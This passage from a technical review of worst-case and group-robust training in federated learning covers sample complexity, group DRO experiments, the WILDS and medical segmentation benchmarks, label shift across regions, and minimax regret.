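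However, the result is a randomised model, which picks one of several models at random for each prediction. The same paper proves that if the engineer requires a single model from the original class, some problems need at least $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which removes the saving in data. A majority vote among the models avoids the random choice, but Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao can guarantee only that its worst-case error is at most about twice the best achievable. That may be acceptable if the best achievable error is 2%, but not if it is 30%.

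Adaptive sampling also takes time, because the learner has to see some results before deciding what to collect next. The earlier optimal algorithm needs about $\log(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds of data collection, or about 1,800 for 100 clients and $\varepsilon=0.05$. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) shows that about $\sqrt k$ rounds are enough, or roughly ten here, again ignoring logarithms. If some model in the class is perfect for every client, even three rounds help a great deal.

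One of their constructions shows why. Suppose 1,000 examples are enough to learn any client, but of 100 clients, 89 need only 10 examples, ten need 100, and one needs 1,000. The learner doesn't know how many each client needs. It can draw 10 examples from every client, then 100 from each of the 11 it hasn't yet learned, then 1,000 from the last one, for a total of 3,100. If it had to fix the sample sizes in advance, it would need to draw 1,000 from each client, for a total of 100,000.

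Some of the theoretical saving disappears when labels are noisy. If all clients share a labelling rule and noise flips a constant fraction of labels, say a quarter, one client takes only about $d/\varepsilon$ examples to learn. One might hope that $k$ clients would take $(d+k)/\varepsilon$. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, prove that they take at least on the order of

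$$\frac d\varepsilon+k\,\min\Big\{\frac1{\varepsilon^2},\,\frac d\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

With $d=1{,}000$, 100 clients and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this is 1.1 million labels instead of 110,000. The learner needs the extra labels to check the model on every client. Telling an error rate of 25% from 26% takes on the order of 10,000 labels, whereas telling 0% from 1% takes about 100. The result holds even if each client can have its own model.

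Without assumptions about the labels, the $k/\varepsilon^2$ term in the general bound means that a typical client still has to supply about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so 179 images per writer correspond to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.07 at best. With clever sampling, no client has to supply enough examples to learn a complicated model from scratch, but examples from each client are still needed to measure how well the model works for that client.

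### Networks that fit every training example

Engineers usually train a network with more parameters than examples on a fixed dataset, passing over the data many times. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested worst-case training under these conditions in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their sources were predefined groups rather than clients, but they had the same objective of minimising the largest loss on any source.

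They used three datasets in which some feature usually goes with the correct label but isn't the reason for it. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, waterbirds usually appear over water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are common in the contradictions, so the rarest group is sentences that contain such a word but do follow from the other sentence.

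The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent, for training on the average loss (ERM) and for group DRO. "Strong penalty" means that the $\ell_2$ penalty, which keeps the parameters small, is 1,000 to 10,000 times its usual strength.

| Dataset | Setting | Training data: ERM | Training data: group DRO | Fresh data: ERM | Fresh data: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
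| | strong penalty | 35.7 | 97.5 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| | early stopping | 7.1 | 74.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | standard | 99.9 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| | strong penalty | 40.4 | 93.4 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| | early stopping | 14.2 | 85.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | standard | 99.9 | 99.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| | early stopping | 78.6 | 83.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Under standard settings, both methods classify nearly every training example correctly, including those in the worst group. But on fresh data from CelebA, both get 41.1% of that group right. Group DRO has little left to improve, because the worst group's training loss is already close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no benefit in this regime. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 17 points under standard settings.

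Average training and group DRO perform differently once a strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting all the training data. Average training then fits the small groups poorly, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 60.0% to 21.3%. Regularisation alone therefore does not protect a minority, and can do it a lot of harm. Group DRO keeps its training accuracy on the worst group fairly high, and most of that accuracy now carries over to fresh data. Early stopping worked on all three datasets, but a stronger penalty did not help on MultiNLI.

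Comparing the two methods in the same row favors group DRO, since nobody would choose a setting that ruins average training. Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, and group DRO still had a large advantage. Switching from average training to group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. Sampling equally often from every group did almost as well as group DRO on the first two (88.0% and 83.3%) but slightly worse than average training on the third (64.8%). The tuning relied on validation data with group labels. In a federated setting, this would require held-out examples from every client the engineer wants to protect.

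Even with a strong penalty, accuracy falls more between training and fresh data for small groups than for large ones. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of group DRO fell by 15.4 points for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the training loss of each group, where $n_g$ is its size and $C$ is a constant chosen on validation data. With $C=2$, the addition is 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so the small group gets more weight in training than its measured loss alone would give it. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It follows the same square-root rule as the skewness bound. With clients of equal size it would change nothing, because every client would get the same addition.

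### Why the weights stop mattering

If a model has zero loss on every training example, every weighted average of those losses is also zero. All such models are therefore equally good for average and worst-case training, and the training algorithm determines which one the engineer gets. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that for some kinds of model, the algorithm reaches the same solution whatever the weights. Their result covers any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples, including group DRO and training on the superquantile.

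The simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples, which predicts $\theta\cdot x$ and has a squared loss. The gradient for one example is a multiple of its input $x$. A weight makes that multiple larger or smaller but can't change its direction, so if training starts from zero, the parameters are always a combination of the training inputs. Suppose client 1 has one example with input $(1,1,0)$ and correct output 1, and client 2 has one with input $(0,1,1)$ and correct output $-1$. Infinitely many parameter vectors fit both, such as $(1,0,-1)$ and $(2,-1,0)$. The combinations of the two inputs have the form

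$$\theta=a\,(1,1,0)+b\,(0,1,1),$$

and fitting both examples requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$. The only solution is $a=1$, $b=-1$, which gives $\theta=(1,0,-1)$. Giving client 2 a hundred times the weight makes training fit its example sooner, but training still ends at $(1,0,-1)$.

Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between the final predictions with and without reweighting shrinks to zero. In classification with logistic loss, the parameters of a linear model grow without bound, but their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, however the training examples are weighted.

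They also explain why the penalty has to be so strong. If a penalised wide network with squared loss can still reach a training loss below some small $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unpenalised average training by at most the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$. The penalty therefore changes predictions substantially only when it noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In a small demonstration with six images of digits, average training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters without a penalty and with a weak one. Their parameters differed when the penalty was 100 times stronger than the weak one.

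The theory assumes a linear or extremely wide network and unlimited training time. Real networks satisfy neither condition exactly, which may be why group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds despite a perfect fit. The theory also has little bearing on models that can't fit their training data. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the networks fitted nearly all the training photographs but predicted only about a quarter of the next words in their training text. People continue the same words in different ways, so a next-word model always has some loss left, and the weights determine how that loss is divided among users. The problem is more serious for a hospital that trains a large image network on a few thousand scans.

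Zhai and colleagues suggest using more data or a better pretrained network, either of which changes the solution that training reaches. They also suggest a loss that requires a wider margin for examples from small groups. The weights can also affect the final direction if the loss falls off as a power of the margin instead of exponentially like the logistic loss.

### Stopping early and drawing more often

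Loss weights change the course of training even when they don't change the final model, so it matters when the engineer stops. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on two common digits, with 100 images each, and two rare ones, with 10 each. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the rare ones from each other only at step 183. With weights that made up for the imbalance, it had improved on all these distinctions by step 70.

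Their simplified model of a network reproduces this order. If the common classes have $R$ times as many examples as the rare ones, the model takes about $\sqrt R$ times as long to learn to tell the rare classes apart as it does the common ones, or about three times as long for $R=10$. Suitable weights bring the two learning times close together, but training with or without them eventually reaches the same solution. This explains why early stopping made group DRO work well on the rare groups but left average training so poor on them. However, the experiment used imbalanced classes, and clients can be hard to learn for reasons other than having little data.

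Stopping early can also improve average performance. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that, with the right stopping time, the excess error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, for any problem that a logistic model describes correctly. In the paper's example, the error grows again once training starts to fit every data point. The proof assumes that the right stopping time is known, but finding it in practice takes validation data.

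Another way to keep the loss weights effective is to limit which parameters training can change. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to choose these weights when only the last layer of a trained network is retrained. That layer has few parameters compared with the number of examples, so it can't fit them all and has to make trade-offs between groups.

Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao dispute that strong regularisation is necessary. They repeated the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, but drew examples from hard groups more often instead of giving those groups' losses a larger weight. Under standard settings, their method's worst-group accuracy was 88.9% on CelebA (against 41.7% for group DRO in their runs), 86.4% on Waterbirds (against 76.9%) and 70.3% on MultiNLI (against 66.6%). They attribute group DRO's lower accuracy to reweighting, which they say makes the adversary too weak.

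These large differences don't refute the theory. Drawing an example twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight, so resampling and reweighting should end at the same model if both fit the training data perfectly. On CelebA, average accuracy with resampling was about 92%, close to that of Sagawa and colleagues' early-stopped network and well below the 94.7% of their fully fitted one. That suggests the resampled network had not reached a perfect fit. Resampling was also not reliably better. With early stopping on MultiNLI, it got only 43.1% of the worst group right, against 77.7% for group DRO.

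Recent comparisons are less favourable to group DRO, the standard method, than the original results were. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that group DRO generally beat a form of last-layer retraining on average accuracy across groups, though it took longer to converge. Its gains were smaller than those of two other correction methods, and smaller than the researchers had expected from its reputation. On one artificial dataset, the network misclassified nearly all the minority examples before group DRO and classified about half of them correctly afterwards, but its accuracy on the majority fell somewhat.

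In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label sentences in messages between patients and clinicians. The groups were nine kinds of communication, such as giving information or sharing a decision, and some were rare. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, standard group DRO lowered the three smaller models' scores for these nine labels by an average of 1.9 points out of 100. The training set had only 1,268 sentences, so a small batch may contain few or no examples of a rare group, and the measured group losses fluctuate from step to step.

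Their version averages each group's loss over many steps and raises the weights only of groups that stay hard, without lowering the other groups' weights. It improved on ordinary fine-tuning for all four models, by 1.1 points on average across the nine labels and their subdivisions. Stronger regularisation helped here too, lowering validation loss in all nine groups and narrowing the range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

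## How worst-case training fares on unseen reviewers, hospitals and regions

Many of the tests so far used differences that experimenters had built in, such as recoloured digits or birds pasted onto new backgrounds. Worst-case training has done less well on natural shifts, which are more relevant. In results from 2020 and 2021, Koh and colleagues found that group DRO beat average training on only one of the ten WILDS datasets.

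### Amazon reviewers

Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, and tested it on reviewers who had contributed no training data. Training to minimize average loss gave a mean accuracy of 71.9%, but accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 53.8%.

Some of this spread is luck, because each test reviewer supplied only 75 reviews. If the model's true accuracy were 71.9% for everybody, the measured accuracies would still have a standard deviation of

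$$\sqrt{\frac{0.719\times0.281}{75}}\approx0.052,$$

or about five points, and the 10th percentile would be 65.4% by Koh and colleagues' calculation. The actual figure is far lower, and individual reviewers range from 12% to 100%. If true accuracies are roughly normally distributed, removing the luck would raise the 10th percentile only to about 55%. The model really does serve some reviewers much worse than others.

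Three methods that use the reviewers' identities in training failed to fix this. Group DRO minimises the loss on the training reviewer the model serves worst. CORAL penalises differences between reviewers in the means and covariances of the network's internal features. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) penalises features that would need a different final classifier for each reviewer. The table gives accuracies in per cent, all measured on fresh reviews.

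| Method | Known reviewers: mean | Known reviewers: 10th percentile | Unseen reviewers: mean | Unseen reviewers: 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training | 74.7 | 57.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Group DRO | 72.5 | 55.8 | 70.0 | 53.3 |
| CORAL | 73.4 | 55.1 | 71.1 | 52.9 |
| IRM | 72.9 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 52.4 |
| Equal weight for each star rating | 70.7 | 54.4 | 68.6 | 52.0 |

For unseen reviewers, group DRO and average training are effectively tied at the 10th percentile. They differ by half a point, which is less than one review in 75. Group DRO's mean is clearly lower.

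The columns for known reviewers show that group DRO did no better than average training even for people it had trained on, so its poor results on new reviewers can't be only because they fall outside the mixture set. Koh and colleagues chose training and test reviewers at random from one pool, and a new reviewer who gives low ratings may well resemble a mixture of training reviewers who do the same. The low worst-case loss in training apparently didn't carry over to new reviews, even from known reviewers.

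Small samples are one likely reason. Training reviewers have 196 reviews on average, and some have only 75. By the calculation used earlier for handwriting, the 95% margin for all 1,252 reviewers at once is about 0.16 with 196 reviews each and 0.26 with 75. These margins are too wide to reliably identify the worst-served reviewer. Training also used batches of eight reviews, so each step measured the losses of at most eight reviewers.

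Conflicting labelling rules can also limit what worst-case training achieves. In one training review, the reviewer complains that a pair of shoes loses its colour quickly but gives them five stars. If most people would give three stars for the same text, putting extra weight on this reviewer only moves the errors to other reviewers. Koh and colleagues accept that some reviewers' texts may reveal little about their ratings. Training a model on the hard reviewers alone would test this directly, but they had too few reviews. They did run such a test on records of police stops in New York, where a model that predicted whether a pedestrian carried a weapon was least precise for Black pedestrians and in the Bronx. Training only on those groups didn't substantially improve performance on them. Giving a group more weight in a shared model is unlikely to help if a model trained only on that group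 does no better.

The Amazon comparison was fair to group DRO in some ways. Koh and colleagues selected models on a separate set of unseen reviewers and used early stopping, which had helped group DRO elsewhere. But they used the same learning rate and penalty for every method. They also treated each reviewer as a group, a choice Mohri and colleagues advise against when there are many clients. The benchmark reports the 10th percentile, while group DRO concentrates on the single worst reviewer. A capped mixture set would have matched the 10th percentile more closely, and Δ-FL, which uses one, improved tail performance on unseen handwriting. The Amazon result is good evidence against trying to protect every individual reviewer, but it doesn't test moderate mixtures.

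For this benchmark, Koh and colleagues suggest worst-group methods that can handle many groups, or methods that adapt their predictions to each user. One way to adapt is to give the model the user's other reviews, as in the test described earlier.

### Familiar groups and new sources

Group DRO performed best on only one dataset, the one that most closely fits its assumptions. The task is to detect toxic online comments, and the groups depend on which of eight demographic identities a comment mentions. Every group occurs in both the training and test data, so a mixture of the groups can describe any change in their proportions. In the other datasets, the test data contain something that was not in the training data. The table shows seven of the ten datasets. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for the wildlife score, which is an F1 score averaged over species and so gives rare animals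 as much weight as common ones.

| Task | What is new at test time | Average training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst group | only the articles | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellite images, worst region | the years | 32.3 | 30.8 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | the hospital | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Wheat heads in photographs | the countries | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Genetic treatments in cell images | the laboratory batches | 29.9 | 23.0 |
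| Wildlife photographs | the cameras | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| Code completion | the code repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 |

Even the 14-point gain on toxic comments is only partly due to worst-case training. CORAL and IRM reached 65.6% and 66.3% on the worst group, and Koh and colleagues attribute these scores to their implementation, which drew more examples from the minority groups. Simple resampling may therefore account for about ten of the 14 points.

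The satellite images test how models handle change within familiar groups, since the training and test images cover the same five regions but the former date from before 2013 and the latter from 2016 or later. Group DRO gives more weight to the region with the highest loss, yet it lowered accuracy in the worst region by 1.5 points. Including newer images in the training data raised that accuracy by 16 points, to 48.6%. This supports the case for more varied training data. It also means the poor results weren't due to the limits of a single network, which evidently can do much better on the later images.

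Most of these comparisons used group DRO outside the setting it was designed for. Koh and colleagues say they included it on new sources for completeness. They also chose datasets on which average training did much worse after the shift, and left out others on which it did not, such as star ratings by different Yelp users. Harmful shifts are therefore more common in WILDS than among natural shifts in general. If anything, choosing these datasets should have favoured the alternatives to average training, so their failure is stronger evidence against them.

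### Scans from new hospitals

The tissue slides come from only five hospitals, which differ mainly in how they stain tissue. Average training scored 93.2% on fresh slides from the training hospitals and 70.3% on slides from a new one. Mixing slides from known hospitals doesn't produce a new stain, so there is little reason to expect a mixture guarantee to hold at a new hospital. The comparison between average training and group DRO is uninformative because both methods' scores varied by six or seven points between runs.

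Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of medical tests in *FL-MedSegBench*. They used seven federated methods to train networks for segmentation, which means outlining a structure such as a tumour or a blood vessel in an image, and tested them on five datasets not used in training. The usual measure is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 100% for a perfect match and 0% for no overlap.

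None of the seven methods minimises a worst-case loss, so the results can't be used to tell whether doing so would help. They do give some evidence about whether new medical datasets are mixtures of old ones. If a Dice score is an average over images, as it usually is, any model's score on a mixture of the training clients' data must lie within the range of its scores on those clients. The table compares scores on new datasets with that range for FedAvg and for FedLWS, a variant that shrinks each layer of the averaged network by a different amount.

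| New dataset | FedAvg: training clients | FedAvg: new dataset | FedLWS: training clients | FedLWS: new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA (retinal vessels) | 68.5–78.1 | 63.4 | 70.2–80.4 | 66.4 |
| IOSTAR (retinal vessels) | 68.5–78.1 | 64.0 | 70.2–80.4 | 72.4 |
| MSD (prostate) | 76.4–89.0 | 82.2 | 74.5–89.4 | 84.3 |
| Kvasir-SEG (bowel polyps) | 49.7–90.0 | 72.1 | 49.4–87.4 | 20.7 |
| BUS (breast tumours) | 71.9–90.6 | 74.4 | 68.6–87.9 | 74.2 |

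ARIA is below the clients' range under both methods, and IOSTAR is below it under FedAvg. These gaps are only a few points, and the retinal clients have between 22 and 49 images each, so chance could explain part of them. Chance can hardly explain the result for Kvasir-SEG, which scores well inside the range under FedAvg but nearly 29 points below the worst training client under FedLWS. A mixture of the training clients could not score below the worst of them. The prostate and breast datasets pass the test, but this doesn't prove that they are mixtures.

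An engineer who relied on the mixture guarantee would have expected the FedLWS polyp model to score at least 49% at any new hospital. The results for known clients gave no warning, since FedLWS averaged 73.6% on them and FedAvg 74.4%. The other six methods scored between 71% and 75% on Kvasir-SEG. Zhu and colleagues conclude that performance on new data depends strongly on how well a method does across the participating clients, but this case is a clear exception. They advise against deploying such adaptive methods without thorough tests on outside data.

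Among the methods that train one shared model, FedRDN did best on the hardest polyp client, scoring 65.9% compared with 49.7% for FedAvg. During training, FedRDN randomly alters each client's images using statistics gathered from all clients. So a method can improve the worst client a great deal without a worst-case objective, although Zhu and colleagues report no FedRDN results for the new datasets.

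### Brain tumours at 32 institutions

The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge tested models at many more sites. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 round, which evaluated 41 models on brain scans from 32 institutions on six continents. Of these institutions, 24 had contributed no training data. All 41 models were trained conventionally on pooled data rather than by federated learning.

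Most models did well at most institutions. The winning model's median Dice score was above 0.9 at most sites, while two human experts who outline the same tumour reach about 0.83. At a few institutions, however, scores were clearly lower, especially for the tumour core and the part that lights up after an injection of contrast dye. The best models scored about the same at any given institution but varied much more from one institution to the next, so a hospital with poor results would have gained little by switching to another leading model.

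The winning model failed on some patients even at institutions that had supplied training data, so unfamiliar scanners and patients may not explain all of its failures. Among the failures they could inspect, Zenk and colleagues found scans where the model had mistaken signs of another disease for swelling around the tumour, and others where it had missed small patches of tumour separate from the main mass. A worst-case guarantee over hospitals gives these patients little protection, because a hospital with 95 excellent outlines and five useless ones can still have a good average.

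Zenk and colleagues also checked the experts' outlines for 1,201 test patients from 16 institutions and excluded 125 patients (10.4%) from the final analysis because their outlines had major errors. In 43 cases, blood was marked as tumour, a mistake also found in the training data. If such errors are concentrated at one hospital, worst-case training may give that hospital extra weight because its labels are wrong.

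FeTS shows that models that perform well on average can fail at particular sites, but it didn't test worst-case training. The entrants knew which institution each training scan came from, but none developed a method that used this information. Only one model was designed to handle distribution shift, by recalculating some of the network's internal statistics on the test scans. It came ninth, but the models also differed in many other ways, so its rank is weak evidence about the technique.

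A separate task simulated federated training across 23 sites. Some entrants adjusted each site's weight by its recent validation loss or by how far its model was from the average model, and found that this worked better than FedAvg. The top-ranked team trained on only the six largest sites in each round, which is nearly the opposite of protecting a small, badly served hospital. But the ranking was based on overall accuracy and training speed, so the teams had no reason to focus on the worst site. The reported results of the 2024 round are also averages. According to *Validation of open-source deep learning segmentation tools for automated glioma volumetry*, six teams took part and the best method had mean Dice scores of 0.73 to 0.76 for the three tumour regions.

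### When the same answers mean something different elsewhere

A row in a census table often lacks information a person would need to label it, whereas an image usually contains most of it. Two people with the same age, education and occupation can have very different incomes if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico, so the labelling rule changes with the place. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how much of the performance loss under natural shifts comes from such changes.

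They trained models on census or traffic records from one place or year and tested them on another. To split the resulting drop in accuracy, they compared the two places on inputs that are common in both. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the input distributions at the old and new places, the shared distribution is proportional to

$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

Suppose 80% of people are young at the old place and 20% at the new one. The formula then gives young and older people equal weight. Suppose also that the model's error rate at the old place is 10% for young people and 30% for older people, and that at the new place these rates are 20% and 40%. The overall error rate rises from 14% at the old place to 36% at the new one. Changing the old place's age mix to half young and half older raises the error rate from 14% to 20%. Keeping that mix but switching to the new place's labels raises it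 to 30%, and then switching to the new place's age mix raises it to 36%. The change in the labelling rule therefore accounts for 10 of the 22 points, and the change in inputs accounts for the other 12.

Liu and colleagues applied this method to 169 pairs of places or years where accuracy fell by more than eight points. In 87.2% of them (80% according to their introduction), changes in the labelling rule accounted for over half of the drop. When a model trained on New York taxi rides predicted which rides in Bogotá would take longer than half an hour, accuracy fell by 16.1 points, all because the labelling rule had changed. Changes in the inputs mattered more when the place stayed the same. A model of public health insurance in New York lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and the labelling rule accounted for only 13% of that drop.

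A labelling rule can change between places because the data lack a relevant variable. A model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 lost about 10 points of accuracy when it was moved from California to Puerto Rico. The gap between the two places was especially large for college graduates in fields such as management, finance and education. Liu and colleagues suspected language, since most Puerto Ricans speak Spanish. When they added a census variable for how well people speak English, the drop shrank to about two points. Adding the variable made no significant difference when the new place was South Dakota.

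This affects whether a new region can be a mixture of the training groups. If Californians who speak little English earn about as much as similar Puerto Ricans, then Puerto Rico's labelling rule differs from California's partly because the two language groups occur there in different proportions. Group DRO with those groups could guard against this change. Liu and colleagues instead grouped census data by sex and traffic data by hour of day. Reweighting Californian men and women cannot produce a mainly Spanish-speaking population.

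The study also included methods that don't need predefined groups, such as training on the superquantile of individual losses. With a tail threshold of 0.2, this limits the mean loss of every subgroup that makes up at least a fifth of the training data, even if nobody recorded what its members have in common. That would cover Californians with little English if there were enough of them. But it would also cover the fifth of Californians whose incomes are hardest to predict for any reason, and training would concentrate on them.

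The robust methods did well in three of the seven main comparisons and poorly in the others, and their results depended heavily on the settings. Liu and colleagues tried a generous 200 combinations of settings for each method. But they built the DRO methods on neural networks, whereas ensembles of decision trees, which often do better on tabular data, were competitive in six of the seven comparisons. They also chose the settings using data from the place where the models were trained, which is unreliable when labelling rules change. Across all methods and settings, accuracy in California explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. Choosing the settings with data from Puerto Rico made the DRO methods noticeably better, but an engineer has no such data for an unseen region.

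The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Robust methods still did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of settings mattered more than the choice or size of the set of distributions a method guarded against. This is strong evidence against expecting a generic worst-case method to improve a model's performance in a new region. It is weaker evidence about mixtures of clients, because each model in the original study was trained on data from a single place. Training a model on 40 states and testing it on the other ten would be a more direct test.

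Adding a little data from the new place helped more dependably. Liu and colleagues tried five ordinary methods with 250 labelled Puerto Rican records added to the Californian training data. Choosing records from the kinds of people for whom the two places differed most worked better than choosing Puerto Ricans at random. However, their search for those people had already used labelled records from Puerto Rico.

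## What protecting the worst-off users costs, and how to measure who is worst off

Protecting the hardest clients often makes a model worse for everyone else. Average performance fell in two of the first three experiments with worst-case training, although Δ-FL at a moderate threshold lowered both the mean and the tail error on handwriting. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the hardest clients gain, which can't be inferred from a high loss alone. A hospital may have a high loss because the model was trained on too few scans like its own, because no scan could confirm its patients' diagnoses, or because its staff mislabelled the images. Giving the hospital more weight in training helps if its scans are just rare, achieves little if the diagnosis is inherently uncertain, and can harm every hospital if the labels are wrong.

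### When rare data and wrong labels look alike

Wu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPCA*, combined rare data and wrong labels in one experiment. They divided image collections among simulated clients, added visual noise to a few clients' images to make them rare, and flipped labels for some of the other clients. In the photograph task below, about two fifths of the clients had 80% of their labels flipped. In the skin-disease task, about a tenth had every label flipped. "Worst" is the lower of the percentage accuracies on clean and noisy test images, and "average" is their mean.

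| Method | Photographs: worst | Photographs: average | Skin disease: worst | Skin disease: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 59.0 | 71.4 | 37.8 | 52.8 |
| q-FFL | 64.9 | 74.9 | 43.4 | 54.8 |
| FedGA | 41.2 | 53.0 | 48.0 | 53.3 |
| FedGA with a label-noise filter | 41.4 | 60.3 | 22.7 | 45.2 |
| FedISM | 75.3 | 80.7 | 37.4 | 50.4 |
| FedISM with a label-noise filter | 76.2 | 82.5 | 29.2 | 43.9 |
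| FedPCA | 81.4 | 85.2 | 54.4 | 59.1 |

FedGA and FedISM are other methods that favour badly served clients. On the photographs, FedGA scored 18 points below FedAvg on the measure it is meant to improve. Filters that look for mislabelled clients didn't reliably help, and on skin disease they lowered the worst accuracy by 25 and 8 points. Wu and colleagues tracked the weights in a further test on brain scans. They found that favouring badly served clients gave too much weight to mislabelled ones, and that adding a filter took weight away from rare clients as well as mislabelled ones. This probably explains the poor results.

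FedPCA also measures how far apart the network's internal features place the different classes, without using the client's labels. If the classes are poorly separated and the loss is high, the data are probably rare. If the classes are well separated but the network's predictions still don't match the labels, the labels are probably wrong. This worked in all the tests, though FedPCA also uses a training technique that FedAvg lacks, so its lead over FedAvg isn't all due to better detection. The test images had the same kinds of noise as the training images, and the tests included no new clients.

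Dishonest clients are harder to catch because they can adapt to the rule. *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources* (2021) gives more weight to clients with low losses, so a dishonest client would report a tiny loss, whereas under worst-case training it would exaggerate its loss. The same paper concedes that its method gives less weight to honest clients whose data are difficult, and that telling "corrupted" from "just different" is technically hard. Privacy makes this harder because the server can't inspect the data, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) points out. The problem remains open. In the version of q-FFL that *FUSE* (2026) studies, the server receives each client's update already multiplied by a factor that depends on the client's loss, so it can't check the update or the factor separately.

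### Loss and regret

Even with honest clients and correct labels, some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that the best possible model for client A has a loss of 0.05 on A's data, while the best possible model for client B has a loss of 0.60 on B's. An engineer has to choose between two models:

| | Loss: A | Loss: B | Largest loss | Regret: A | Regret: B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
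| First model | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Second model | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

A client's regret is its loss minus the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve for it:

$$R_i(w)=F_i(w)-F_i^*,\qquad F_i^*=\min_{w'}F_i(w').$$

Minimizing worst-case loss selects the second model, which raises A's loss by 0.35 and lowers B's by only 0.05. Minimizing worst-case regret selects the first model. B's loss is still much higher than A's under that model, but a better model could remove very little of it.

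A bound on every client's regret also covers every mixture of clients. The regret on a mixture is the loss on it minus the lowest loss that any single model could achieve on it. No single model can do better on the blend than if each client had its own best model, so

$$F(w;p_\pi)-\min_{w'}F(w';p_\pi)\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_iF_i(w)-\sum_i\pi_iF_i^*\;=\;\sum_i\pi_iR_i(w)\;\le\;\max_iR_i(w).$$

For any user who is a mixture of A and B, the first model therefore comes within 0.05 of the best that a single model could do. As with loss, the bound doesn't apply to a user who isn't a mixture.

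The choice of measure makes a big difference in the coin-toss example of Mohri and colleagues. Client 1's labels are perfectly predictable, so its lowest possible loss is 0, while client 2's is 0.693. Minimizing the worst-case loss gives $p=0.5$, where client 1 has a regret of 0.693 and client 2 has none. Minimizing the largest regret gives $p=0.8$, where both clients have a regret of 0.223. Average training gives $p=0.75$, which is closer to client 2's best model, $p=0.5$. Switching from average training to worst-case regret therefore raises client 2's loss, to 0.916, even though client 2 already had the higher loss.

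That is reasonable if the aim is to divide the extra loss from using one model among the users. It is less reassuring for a hospital deciding whether the model is safe, since a diagnosis that is wrong 65% of the time is no use to a patient even if no model could do better. Regret also depends on the class of models. If B's high loss comes from a network too small for its images, a larger network might remove it, but the regret calculation treats it as unavoidable.

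### Minimax regret and its benchmarks

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes training for the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is a model's loss on a distribution minus the lowest loss any available model achieves on it. The paper illustrates this with two distributions, one that always produces 0.1 and one that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model predicts a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error. Minimizing worst-case loss selects 0.6, whose largest loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But most of that loss comes from the randomness of the second distribution, and 0.6 has a regret of 0.21 on the first. Minimizing worst-case regret therefore selects 0.3, whose largest regret is 0.03.

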